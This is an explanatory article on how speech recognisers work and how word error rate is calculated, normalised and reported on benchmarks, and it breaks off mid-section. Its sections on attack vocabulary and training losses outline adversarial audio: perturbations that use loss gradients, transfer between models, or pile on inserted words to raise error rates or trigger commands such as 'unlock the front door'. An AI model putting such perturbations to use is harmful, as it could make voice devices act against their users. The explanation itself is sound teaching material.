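# Word error rate in speech recognition, and how adversarial audio can maximise it

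## How a speech recogniser turns sound into words and commands

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. People use it to dictate messages, caption video, and operate phones, cars and household devices by voice. In 1952, a Bell Labs machine could recognise ten spoken digits from a single speaker, and current recognisers transcribe open-ended speech in dozens of languages. Researchers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate (WER), roughly the share of spoken words it gets wrong. Adversarial audio is sound that someone has deliberately altered to raise that rate or to make a device act on a command nobody gave, preferably without a human listener noticing much.

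One example will serve for the whole process. Somebody at home says to a smart speaker, "Turn off the kitchen light."

### From air pressure to a spectrogram

The sentence reaches the microphone as rapid changes in air pressure. The device measures the pressure at regular intervals (sampling) and rounds each measurement to an integer (quantisation). A common rate for microphone speech is 16,000 samples a second, with each sample a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*). Capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, so this rate captures frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. The average word in natural conversation lasts about a quarter of a second (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Automatic Speech Recognition*), so the five-word command lasts about 1.25 seconds and becomes about 20,000 integers. An attacker changes this list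 of integers, which is called the waveform.

Individual samples reveal little about which sound the speaker made. Most recognisers therefore convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. The software cuts the waveform into overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and a Fourier transform computes the energy at each frequency within each window. It then pools those energies into 80 or 128 bands spaced along the mel scale,

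mel(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700),

which gives fine resolution at low frequencies and coarse resolution at high ones, much as human hearing does. Finally it takes logarithms, which among other things makes the result less sensitive to a speaker who moves nearer to the microphone. The command is now a grid of about 125 columns. Some systems, such as the speech model HuBERT, skip the spectrogram and learn their own filters from the raw samples.

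### Phonemes and expectations

A phoneme is a speech sound that can distinguish one word from another, such as the first sounds of "pin" and "bin". A speaker makes both by closing and opening the lips, but the vocal folds vibrate only for the "b". Vowels are easier to identify in the recorded sound because the shape of the vocal tract amplifies certain frequency bands, called formants. Jurafsky and Martin show the lowest two formants at about 268 and 2,416 Hz for the vowel in "tea", and at 903 and 1,695 Hz for the vowel in "cat". Recognisers make errors when such patterns are similar for different sounds or vary between speakers.

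Older recognisers treated phonemes as an explicit stage. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of separately trained parts: an acoustic model, a pronunciation dictionary and a language model. Modern "end-to-end" systems replace the pipeline with one neural network that maps sound directly to letters or to tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Phonemes are now mainly a way of describing the sounds the network has to tell apart.

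Sound alone often leaves the matter open. In quick speech "turn off the" and "turn of the" are nearly the same. The classical rule for choosing between them, which *Analysis of Domain Shift across ASR Architectures* (2025) sets out, is to pick the word sequence W that maximises

P(X | W) · P(W),

where X is the acoustic evidence. P(X | W) expresses how well the sound fits the words, and P(W) how probable the words were before anybody spoke. "Turn off the kitchen light" is a far more likely English sentence than its rival, so it can win even if the audio slightly favours "of". The same arithmetic can of course work against a speaker who really did say something unusual.

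In *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) measured how much these expectations contribute. They used a recogniser trained on English audiobooks to transcribe the harder test recordings, with and without a separate language model. The language model cut WER from 5.00% to 3.88%. When they restricted the recogniser to 0.3 seconds of sound around each point, WER rose to 40.83% without the language model and 18.05% with it. Knowledge of the language therefore made up for much of the missing sound, but far from all of it. Noise and adversarial audio also degrade the acoustic evidence, but the experiment tested neither, so its figures may not apply to them.

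### Encoder and decoder

A modern recogniser first passes the spectrogram to an encoder, a neural network that outputs a shorter sequence of vectors. Each vector summarises the sound at one moment, taking into account the sound around it. OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used open recogniser, takes in 30 seconds of audio as 3,000 columns and reduces them to 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. The kitchen command would take up about 62 of them. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes heavier compression, to 12.5 vectors a second, or about 16 for the same command.

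The decoder turns these vectors into text. Four families of decoder are in common use.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the simplest decoder. For every encoder vector, the network gives a probability to each letter or token and to a special "blank". The software then merges consecutive repeated labels and deletes the blanks. The blank is needed for double letters, because the labels o, f, f collapse to "of", whereas o, f, blank, f collapse to "off". In *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents Meta's recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, the CTC decoder is a single linear layer on top of the encoder. CTC treats the labels as independent of one another given the audio, so it can compute them all at once but has no direct way to learn which words follow which. Jurafsky and Martin conclude that CTC does not learn a language model from its training data, but Zeineldeen and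 colleagues cite evidence that the encoder does learn one.

A transducer adds a small network that processes the tokens already produced, and a joint network that combines its output with the current encoder vector. If the most probable result is a token, the system outputs it and stays at the same vector. If the result is a blank, the system moves on to the next vector. A transducer can work with only the audio received so far, which makes it suitable for live transcription.

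An attention-based encoder-decoder produces the transcript one token at a time. Before producing each token, it uses cross-attention to weight all the encoder vectors by their relevance to that token. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, so the decoder also acts as a language model. Whisper is a model of this type, and OpenAI trained its second version on 680,000 hours of speech.

The newest arrangement uses a large language model (LLM) as the decoder. *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) lists its usual parts as a speech encoder, a projector and the LLM. The projector shortens the encoder's output and maps it into the space in which the LLM represents words, so the prompt can contain both audio and text. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a current example in which the LLM's general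 knowledge helps with ambiguous names and words that sound alike, and an auxiliary CTC branch supplies a rough first transcript. *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026) mixes the LLM and CTC families by adapting a pretrained LLM to produce CTC labels in parallel instead of writing token by token.

All four are in use. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) maintain a public comparison of recognisers, the *Open ASR Leaderboard*. Among the open models listed by 27 March 2026, they counted 32 encoder-decoder models with a transformer decoder, 26 models with CTC, 12 with an LLM and 8 with a transducer, counting hybrids twice. The table gives one strong model from each family. Speed is the seconds of audio transcribed per second of computing, with all models run on the same hardware.

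| Decoder | How it produces text | Example | Average WER | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | One label per encoder vector, all at once | NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| Transducer | A token or a blank at each step, given earlier tokens | NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| Encoder-decoder | Token by token, attending to the encoded audio | Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 |
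| LLM | Token by token, with audio placed in the prompt | IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | 5.52% | 280 |

In every family of recogniser, the decoder outputs probabilities, and a search method uses them to choose a transcript. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which is fast but leaves no way to correct an early mistake. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial transcripts; Zeineldeen and colleagues used 64. At each step it extends each partial transcript with possible next tokens, adds up the log probabilities (including a weighted score from a separate language model, if there is one) and keeps the fixed number with the highest scores. For example, "turn of" might score highest after two words but fall behind another candidate once "the kitchen light" follows. The transcript finally chosen is called the hypothesis, and evaluators compare it with the reference, the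 transcript they take as correct.

### What the two training losses measure

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how poorly the network's probabilities fit the correct transcript. Attackers later try to raise two such losses.

Encoder-decoder and LLM recognisers use cross-entropy loss. For a correct transcript y₁, …, yₘ and audio X it is

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X).

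If the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. In standard training, the earlier tokens in this formula are always the correct ones. In use, the decoder has to rely on its own earlier output instead, so one wrong word can lead to others, an effect the loss does not measure.

CTC needs a different calculation, since nobody has marked which moment of the recording holds which letter. An alignment is one way of spreading the transcript over the encoder vectors. CTC loss adds up the probabilities of every alignment A that collapses to the correct transcript Y, and takes the negative logarithm:

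L = −log Σ_A Π_t p(a_t | X).

With three vectors, the word "of" has five possible alignments: o-o-f, o-f-f, blank-o-f, o-blank-f and o-f-blank. A real sentence has an enormous number, but an algorithm that merges the parts that alignments share makes it feasible to sum their probabilities. The loss is high when the alignments that give the correct transcript have a low total probability.

Both losses change smoothly as the waveform changes, whereas WER counts wrong words and so changes in jumps. An attacker can therefore use the gradient of either loss to work out how to alter the audio.

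### From words to action

Before the smart speaker can switch off the light, it needs an intent, which is the action it infers the person wants, and usually one or more slots, which are the details the action requires. Here the intent is to switch off a light, and the slot specifies the kitchen light. Some wrong words change neither, but a single wrong word can reverse the intent, as when the system transcribes "off" as "on".

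A system can get from speech to intent in two ways. In a cascade, a recogniser writes a transcript and a separate language-understanding stage, now often an LLM, works from the text alone. A speech language model takes in the audio and produces the answer or action directly, without a transcript. To measure how much transcription errors harm a cascade's results, researchers can give the understanding stage a perfect transcript, as *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) does.

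Language models that take audio directly often make the same mistakes as those that read a recogniser's transcript. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared speech language models with cascades, in which Whisper transcribes the audio and the same underlying LLM reads the transcript. When sorting news stories by topic, the speech model Ultravox and its matching cascade agreed almost perfectly, and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. On a question about a "mountie", both misrecognised the word as "Amante", which removed the clue that the question was about Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. Billa also found that the words of the transcript emerge in the speech models' intermediate layers, and that removing the text information there damaged performance. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, diverged more from its cascade.

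The cascades handled background noise better in these tests. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash led the strongest cascade by 2.0 percentage points at judging the sentiment of a sentence in clean audio, but trailed it by 5.6 when babble carried as much energy as the speech. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports the reverse for spoken questions in Korean, where a speech language model beat a comparable Whisper cascade in every condition, and by its widest margin in the heaviest noise. That comparison used only one speech model, and both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Which route is more robust evidently depends on the language, the task and the models. Removing the visible transcript does not seem to prevent mishearing.

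### The vocabulary of attack

A perturbation is a signal that an attacker adds to a recording to change the recogniser's output. If x is the waveform of the command and δ is the perturbation, the recogniser receives x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong transcript, such as "Turn of the chicken fight". A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces one particular wrong transcript or action, such as "unlock the front door".

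Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, they have the model's parameters and gradients, so they can calculate how each sample of the waveform affects the loss. With black-box access, they see at most the model's outputs. An attacker without white-box access to a product may build a perturbation on another model and hope it also works on the product. If it does, the perturbation is said to transfer. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training a perturbation generator to raise the CTC loss of one recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, and then trying it unchanged on HuBERT and Whisper. The paper also separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of the speech. An attacker who alters a stored recording has the whole utterance, but one who interferes with live speech must act before the speaker has finished.

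Any recogniser fails if the added sound is loud enough, so an attack result means little without a limit on δ. The usual limit is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the speech / energy of the perturbation).

The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared samples, and a higher SNR means a fainter perturbation. At 0 dB, the speech and the perturbation have equal energy. At 20 dB, the perturbation has one hundredth of the speech's energy, or about a tenth of its amplitude, and at 27 dB it has about one five-hundredth of the energy. Xie and colleagues prefer this measure to a cap on the change in each sample, because such caps are a poor match for what people can hear. SNR is also only a rough guide to audibility, since it doesn't account for the pitch of the added sound or whether the speech covers it.

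## How word error rate is calculated

Rating a recogniser and measuring the damage from a perturbation both come down to comparing two texts. An evaluator sets the hypothesis against the reference and counts three kinds of error. A substitution puts a different word in place of a reference word, a deletion leaves a reference word out, and an insertion adds a word with no counterpart in the reference. If S, D and I are the three counts and N is the number of words in the reference, then

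WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose somebody says "turn off the hall light" and the recogniser writes "turn of the whole light on". "Off" became "of", "hall" became "whole", and "on" was added. Two substitutions and one insertion make three errors, which are divided by the five words in the reference to give a WER of 3/5, or 60%. Each error counts the same, however much it changes the meaning.

### Aligning the two transcripts

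Software has to work out which words in that example's reference transcript correspond to which words in the recogniser's output. Comparing them by position fails as soon as a word goes missing. If the recogniser drops only "turn", that method pairs "turn" with "off" and "off" with "the", and counts five errors instead of one.

Scoring software looks instead for the smallest number of edits that turn one text into the other, a quantity known as the Levenshtein distance or edit distance. Let E(i, j) be the smallest number of edits between the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the hypothesis. If one side is empty, every word on the other side is an error, so E(i, 0) = i and E(0, j) = j. Otherwise, as Ouzerrout (2024), in *Universal-WER*, sets out, E(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

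- E(i−1, j) + 1, which treats reference word i as deleted;
- E(i, j−1) + 1, which treats hypothesis word j as inserted;
- E(i−1, j−1) + c, which pairs the two words, where c is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ.

The software fills in a table from the top left. Here the reference is down the side, the hypothesis is along the top, and the best path is in bold.

| | (start) | turn | of | the | whole | light | on |
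|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| turn | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| off | 2 | 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| the | 3 | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| hall | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| light | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** | **3** |

In the cell where "hall" meets "whole", coming from above or from the left gives 2 + 1, and coming diagonally gives 1 + 1 because the words differ. The smallest result is 2. The bottom right cell holds the total, 3, and tracing the path back from there shows which words the software treated as substituted, deleted or inserted.

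Sometimes two alignments have the same number of errors. For the reference "lamp on" and the hypothesis "on now", substituting both words gives two errors, and so does deleting "lamp", matching "on" and inserting "now". The widely used scoring program sclite, from the US standards institute NIST, chooses the alignment with the lowest total weight, where each insertion or deletion has a weight of 3 and each substitution a weight of 4. Here it chooses the second alignment, which has a total weight of 6 rather than 8, and marks "on" as correct. Once it has chosen an alignment, it counts every error as one. These weights occasionally produce an error count above the minimum. If the reference is A B C D E and the hypothesis is D E X Y Z, five substitutions would be enough, but sclite chooses three deletions and three insertions and so reports six errors.

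The alignment is a best guess at which recognised word corresponds to which spoken word, and it gets worse as errors increase. Hunt (1988), in *Evaluating the performance of connected-word speech recognition systems*, ran simulations and found this kind of matching generally reliable for good recognisers but seriously flawed at low performance levels. A successful untargeted attack reduces performance to those levels. The total number of edits is still well defined, but the split between substitutions, deletions and insertions is less reliable.

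### How the measure became standard

In 1988, Hunt already described the matching algorithm as commonly used. NIST had begun testing recognisers that decade on English read aloud in limited domains. In the 1990s it ran tests with much larger vocabularies together with DARPA, the US defence research agency (for a time called ARPA). Researchers in the ARPA programme agreed on how to handle reference transcripts when the correct wording was uncertain. An evaluator can list both "what are" and "what're" as correct, or mark a mumbled "the" as optional, so that a recogniser gets credit for including it but no penalty for omitting it. The scoring program sclite accepts such alternatives.

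*Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier et al., 2022) attributes the wide adoption of WER to its simplicity, since it requires only a reference transcript. *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation* (McCowan, Moore et al., 2005) points out that dividing by N lets researchers compare results on recordings of different lengths. The paper also criticises this division, for a reason that matters when someone is trying to maximise the rate.

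### Rates above 100%

N counts only the words in the reference, and the formula doesn't limit insertions, so the rate can exceed 100%. If a recogniser transcribes "recognise speech" as "wreck a nice beach", the best alignment has two substitutions and two insertions over two reference words, which gives a rate of 200%. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, so a wrong and wordy transcript can score worse than an empty one. An attacker can therefore push the rate very high by making a recogniser output many extra words.

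Such figures also occur without an attack. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, measured a WER of 287.4% for the small version of Whisper on Malayalam, a language of southern India, and attributed it to many insertions.

Some researchers report "accuracy", meaning 1 − WER. For "wreck a nice beach" this is −100%, which is meaningless as a share. McCowan and colleagues show that 1 − WER equals (H − I)/N, where H is the number of words the recogniser got right, so it is the share of words recognised correctly only when there are no insertions. A transcript that contains every spoken word plus an equal number of extra words has an accuracy of 0%, lower than the 50% for a transcript that contains half the spoken words and nothing else.

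The word correct rate, H/N, stays between 0 and 100% only because it ignores insertions. A sample report in ISIP's tutorial page *Scoring* lists 99.8% of words as correct but a total error of 3.6%, because 37 of the 39 errors were insertions.

### Averaging over many recordings

A test set contains hundreds or thousands of utterances, and there are two common ways to calculate a single word error rate for all of them. Suppose a recogniser gets both words wrong in a two-word utterance and makes no mistakes in an 18-word one. Pooling divides the total number of errors by the total number of reference words, giving 2/20, or 10%. Averaging the two utterances' rates, 100% and 0%, gives 50%.

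The pooled figure matches the usual description of WER as a share of words, and *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) specifies it explicitly. Averaging the rates of individual utterances gives a two-word command as much influence as a long sentence. That may suit a voice assistant, where each command either works or doesn't, but a few short utterances with rates of several hundred per cent can dominate the result. An attack paper that reports the per-utterance average can therefore show a much larger effect than one that pools the same data.

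Empty transcripts also need a rule. If software skips empty hypotheses, a recogniser can score better by outputting nothing. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of African speech that switches between languages, inserts a placeholder so that every reference word counts as an error when the hypothesis is empty. If the reference is empty, N is zero and the utterance has no error rate of its own.

The Open ASR Leaderboard, whose averages appeared in the comparison of decoders above, computes a WER for each dataset and then takes the unweighted mean across datasets. Srivastav and colleagues list 100 hours of financial meetings and 3 hours of TED talks among its English test sets, and the two datasets count equally in the mean.

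### Normalisation

The alignment treats "Light", "light" and "light." as three different words. Evaluators therefore normalise both transcripts first, rewriting them to a common format so that the score reflects misheard words and not styles of writing. The rules OpenAI published with Whisper have become the usual choice; *mu-bench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, calls them the de facto standard. The leaderboard uses an extended version, and the code, from Hugging Face (2022), the company that hosts it, shows what happens to an English transcript:

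1. Convert everything to lower case and delete any text in brackets.
2. Delete fillers such as "um", "uh" and "hmm". AfriSwitch gives the reason: human transcribers and recognisers both write them down inconsistently, so scoring them measures a convention.
3. Expand contractions and titles, so that "won't" becomes "will not" and "dr" becomes "doctor".
4. Remove punctuation, accents and most symbols, and join certain split words, such as "wi fi".
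5. Write numbers as digits, so that "twenty percent" becomes "20%".
6. Change British spellings to American ones, unify variant spellings of names, and join spelled-out acronyms, so that "b b c" becomes "bbc".

If the reference is "Dim the grey lamp to, um, twenty percent, please." and the hypothesis is "dim the gray lamp to 20% please", the recogniser has not misheard anything. The table shows how the score changes as the rules take effect.

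| Rules applied so far | Reference after the rules | Errors / words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dim the grey lamp to, um, twenty percent, please. | 7 / 9 | 78% |
| Case | dim the grey lamp to, um, twenty percent, please. | 6 / 9 | 67% |
| Fillers and punctuation | dim the grey lamp to twenty percent please | 3 / 8 | 38% |
| Numbers | dim the grey lamp to 20% please | 1 / 7 | 14% |
| Spelling | dim the gray lamp to 20% please | 0 / 7 | 0% |

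N also falls from nine words to seven, so any real error that remained would raise the word error rate by more. The size of this effect depends on the language. The number 1984 is one word in German, three in English and six in French when spelled out, but one word in all three when written in digits.

Normalisation rules can change which model has the lower WER. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) scored the same transcripts of cockpit speech in several ways. On the raw text, Whisper Large had a WER of 68.49%, against 70.20% for the faster Turbo version. Under Whisper's English normalisation rules, Turbo had the lower WER, at 48.88% against 52.08% for Large.

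In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) isolated the effect of number formatting on WER. They ran Whisper on speeches from the European Parliament, once as usual and once with a prompt that encouraged it to write numbers as words. The prompted version looked slightly better when scored against English references with the numbers spelled out, with a WER of 8.38% compared with 8.46%. It was clearly worse, at 8.36% compared with 7.87%, once numbers were converted to digits in both the references and the outputs. On Polish parliamentary speeches, the same conversion lowered ordinary Whisper's WER from 15.34% to 13.32%, a change of two percentage points, while leading recognisers often differ by only tenths of a point.

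The same normalisation rules have to apply to both transcripts. Canary 1B, which writes all numbers as words, had a word error rate of 5.95% on the English speeches without number conversion. The rate rose to 6.73% when Kacprzak and Fraś converted only its output, and fell to 5.64% when they converted the references too.

The normalisation rules can also introduce errors. Whisper's English normaliser turns "twelve twenty-five" into "1225" but "12:25" into "12 25", so a correct transcript of the time is counted as having two errors. In the worst cases Kacprzak and Fraś constructed, correctly transcribed lists of numbers had word error rates of 400% and 500%. They also found that the normaliser deletes "mm" as a filler even when it stands for millimetres. The leaderboard's version still lists "mm" as a filler, but it fixes another fault they found, the splitting of "a.m." into two words.

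### Scripts that the rules damage

Whisper's normaliser has only a basic set of rules for languages other than English. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, OpenAI's researchers explained that they lacked the linguistic knowledge to write a full set for every language. One of the basic rules replaces every punctuation sign, symbol and "mark" (Unicode's term for a character that attaches to a letter) with a space.

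In Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Thai, many vowels are written as marks. The normalisation rule removes these marks and splits words where they stood. Manohar and colleagues give the Malayalam for "This is an example", a two-word sentence that becomes five fragments. If a recogniser got one vowel sign wrong in that sentence, it would have one error in two words before normalisation, or 50%. Afterwards it could have no errors in five fragments, because the rule removes both the wrong vowel sign and the right one. Finnish does not have this problem because Unicode can store a letter such as "ä" as a single character.

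Manohar and colleagues scored the small Whisper model with and without the rules. The rules lowered WER by 5.1 percentage points for English and 3.2 for Finnish, but by 21.9 for Hindi, 41.5 for Tamil and 152.2 for Malayalam. Part of each drop is legitimate because the raw transcripts contained punctuation, and the English and Finnish figures suggest roughly how large that part is. Poor recognition doesn't explain the rest, since models specially trained for each language still showed drops of 10.7 points for Hindi, 21.3 for Tamil and 34.1 for Malayalam, against 4.5 for English. Meta and AssemblyAI used the same routine to evaluate their own models, so the distortion also affected results for models other than Whisper.

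Too little normalisation can also make WER misleading. Whisper sometimes writes words of Odia, a language of eastern India, in Latin letters, and ordinary scoring counts these as errors even when the words are right. *SN-WER* (2026) reports that WER on Odia fell from 113% to 102% after allowing for the difference in script. Whether a mark is part of a word depends on the language. AfriSwitch keeps the marks that show tone in some African languages, because removing them would give a recogniser credit for words it had not distinguished from others.

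### Related measures

Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. Counting spaces, "turn off the hall light" has 23 characters, and turning it into "turn of the whole light on" takes seven edits, so the CER is 30%, while the WER is 60%. A CER far below the WER usually means that the wrong words were spelled almost correctly. Ouzerrout found a WER of 69.1% but a CER of only 13.6% for a recogniser transcribing Finnish, which has long words that count as errors if a single letter is wrong. Splitting a word also raises WER more than CER. Writing "key board" for "keyboard" counts as a substitution and an insertion, which gives a WER of 200%, but it adds only one character.

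Character error rate (CER) is the natural choice for languages written without spaces between words. Whisper's rules put a space between all the characters of Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese before scoring, so the resulting "WER" is really a CER.

Sentence error rate is the share of utterances with at least one error. In the ISIP report it was 10.1%, nearly three times the WER. Sentence error rate suits short commands, where one wrong word may cause a failure, but it counts a transcript with one error the same as one that is completely wrong.

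Two further measures address the problem of insertions. In *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL*, Morris, Maier and Green (2004) argued that WER measures the effort needed to correct a transcript, which suits dictation, whereas most other uses depend on how much information the transcript conveys. Their match error rate divides the number of errors by the number of aligned pairs, including insertions and deletions. Their word information lost is 1 minus the product of the share of reference words that the recogniser got right and the share of hypothesis words that are right. The measures compare as follows, where M is the number of words in the hypothesis:

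| Measure | Formula | "turn of the whole light on" | "wreck a nice beach" | Half the words missing | All words right, plus as many extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | (S + D + I) / N | 60% | 200% | 50% | 100% |
| Match error rate | (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I) | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Word information lost | 1 − H² / (N · M) | 70% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Neither of the newer measures can exceed 100%, and both treat missing and extra words equally. However, they stop rising once no word is right. "Wreck a nice beach" scores 100% on both, and so would a hundred words of nonsense, but the nonsense would have a higher WER.

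## What a benchmark error rate does and does not show

A benchmark is a fixed collection of recordings with reference transcripts. A published WER is a recogniser's score on one such collection, or its average over several. In November 2025, Srivastav and colleagues counted about 27,000 speech recognition models on Hugging Face alone, so few people can test every option themselves. If the reference transcripts are right, a published WER is sound evidence of how a recogniser performs on the benchmark's recordings, but how well it predicts performance on other speech is a separate question.

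### An average over changing tests

On 27 March 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard covered 12 datasets and 86 systems from 26 organisations. Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest average WER on short English recordings (under 30 seconds), at 5.42%. Zoom Scribe v1 followed at 5.47% and IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 1B at 5.52%, so first and third place differed by about one error per thousand words. Srivastav and colleagues require model submitters to supply the evaluation script and check it on their own machines before updating the leaderboard, so its figures are better evidence than a developer's own announcement.

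The lowest figure has fallen since March, but the test has changed too. Appen (2026), a company that sells training data, reported in May that Granite Speech 4.1 2B was leading at 5.33%. Audio8's *ARK-ASR-3B* then reached 5.04% and OpenMOSS's *MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B* 4.87%. Those two averages cover seven test sets instead of eight, because the leaderboard stopped running TED-LIUM, a set of TED talks. The talks are easy to transcribe. Cohere's model had a WER of 2.49% on them, and its March average would have been 5.84% without them.

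Dropping the talks also removed a safeguard. Nobody can guarantee that a model has never seen a public test set during training, so Srivastav and colleagues had included in each track at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which discourages companies from training on it. In the short English track, that dataset was TED-LIUM. In an earlier debate among the maintainers, one at Hugging Face argued for leaving Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings, out of the overall score because they could not rule out leaks.

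By August, the evaluation used corrected references for four of the seven remaining sets. *Orze-ASR-3Way*, a 2026 model card from Boson AI, gives results on this version for a system that combines three recognisers. The system keeps the first model's transcript unless the other two agree on a change. One of those two is OpenMOSS's model, so the scores make a useful comparison.

| Test set | Speech | OpenMOSS, older references | Boson AI, August references |
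|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings | 8.37% | 6.93% (corrected) |
| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | 7.84% | 5.24% (corrected) |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 6.78% | 6.68% (corrected) |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | 5.39% | 2.78% (corrected) |
| LibriSpeech "other" | Noisier audiobooks | 2.84% | 2.41% |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 1.63% | 1.58% |
| LibriSpeech "clean" | Audiobooks | 1.21% | 1.02% |
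| Mean | | 4.87% | 3.81% |

About nine tenths of the fall in the mean error rate comes from the four sets with corrected references. The combined system may well be better on those sets, but most of the apparent progress could come from scoring similar transcripts against more accurate references.

Boson AI withdrew its submission on 23 August. In a later version of the card, the company calls the scores "benchmark-fitted", because it had used results on the public test sets to choose among candidate models and combination rules. The system did much worse elsewhere, with a WER between 7.0% and 9.9% on three samples of call-centre speech and 31.0% on 300 utterances from MInDS-14, a collection of spoken banking requests. Faulty references may account for part of the 31%, but a buyer who expected four errors per hundred words would still get many more.

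### Long recordings and meetings

The leaderboard scores recordings longer than 30 seconds separately. Many recognisers have to cut these into pieces, and how they do so affects the result.

| System | Short English | Long English |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% |
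| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 7.83% | 11.0% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 11.2% |

Canary Qwen beat Whisper Turbo by more than two percentage points on short recordings and narrowly lost to it on long ones. Commercial systems took the top four places on long recordings. Srivastav and colleagues do not know why, though they suggest the companies may have tuned their systems for this kind of material. The short and long recordings also differ in the kind of speech they contain. The long ones are earnings calls, TED talks and sociolinguistic interviews, with no audiobooks, so the table cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the kind of speech.

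Speech read aloud is much easier to transcribe than conversation. OpenMOSS's model made about seven times as many errors per word on AMI's meeting recordings as on the clean audiobooks. People in meetings interrupt each other, restart sentences and repeat words.

The references also differ in style. AMI and Earnings22 keep hesitations and repetitions, which some recognisers omit by design. Normalisation deletes fillers such as "um", but if the reference contains "the the" and the recogniser outputs a single "the", that still counts as an error. The same model had a WER of 7.84% on Earnings22 but 1.63% on SPGISpeech, which also consists of business talk. The SPGISpeech references contain no hesitations, which may explain part of the gap. A low WER on meetings therefore means little unless the reader knows which meetings were used and who transcribed them.

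### Wrong references and human parity

WER is calculated as if the reference transcript were correct. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a voice AI company, estimated how often the references in VoxPopuli are wrong. They had four recognisers transcribe the English test recordings and flagged every place where all four agreed on a wording that differed from the reference. They found 1,113 suspected errors, affecting roughly 3% of the reference words and 745 clips (40% of the total). People had separately corrected some of the same transcripts, and 93% of the flagged errors also appeared in their corrections.

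The 40% is therefore an automatic estimate, well supported by human review. It counts clips with at least one suspected error in the reference transcript, though most of the words in those transcripts are right. Even so, a flawless transcriber would have a word error rate of about 3% on VoxPopuli. Lebryk and colleagues conclude that any model below 3% on the original references must be reproducing some of the references' mistakes.

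Claims that machines had matched people at transcription also relied on reference transcripts made by people. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft tested professional transcribers on telephone calls and measured a WER of 5.9% for calls between strangers and 11.3% for calls between friends and family. Their system scored 5.8% and 11.0%. In 2017, Saon and colleagues at IBM repeated the human measurement with a different team of transcribers and more careful checking, and obtained 5.1% and 6.8%. IBM's own system scored 5.5% and 10.3%, so it made more errors than the transcribers in both categories. Later that year, Microsoft's system reached 5.1% on the calls between strangers.

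Both companies scored the human transcribers against the test set's existing transcripts, which other people had made. So the human error rate measured how much two groups of transcribers disagreed, and it depended on how carefully each group worked. The claim also covered only one kind of telephone speech, so it was little guide to performance with noisy rooms, unfamiliar accents or deliberate interference.

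### Do models fit the benchmark?

A recogniser that transcribes what people say is scored as wrong wherever the reference transcript is wrong. Lebryk and colleagues used this to look for models that had adapted to the benchmark itself, testing 11 open models on cases where the audio alone could not justify the reference wording.

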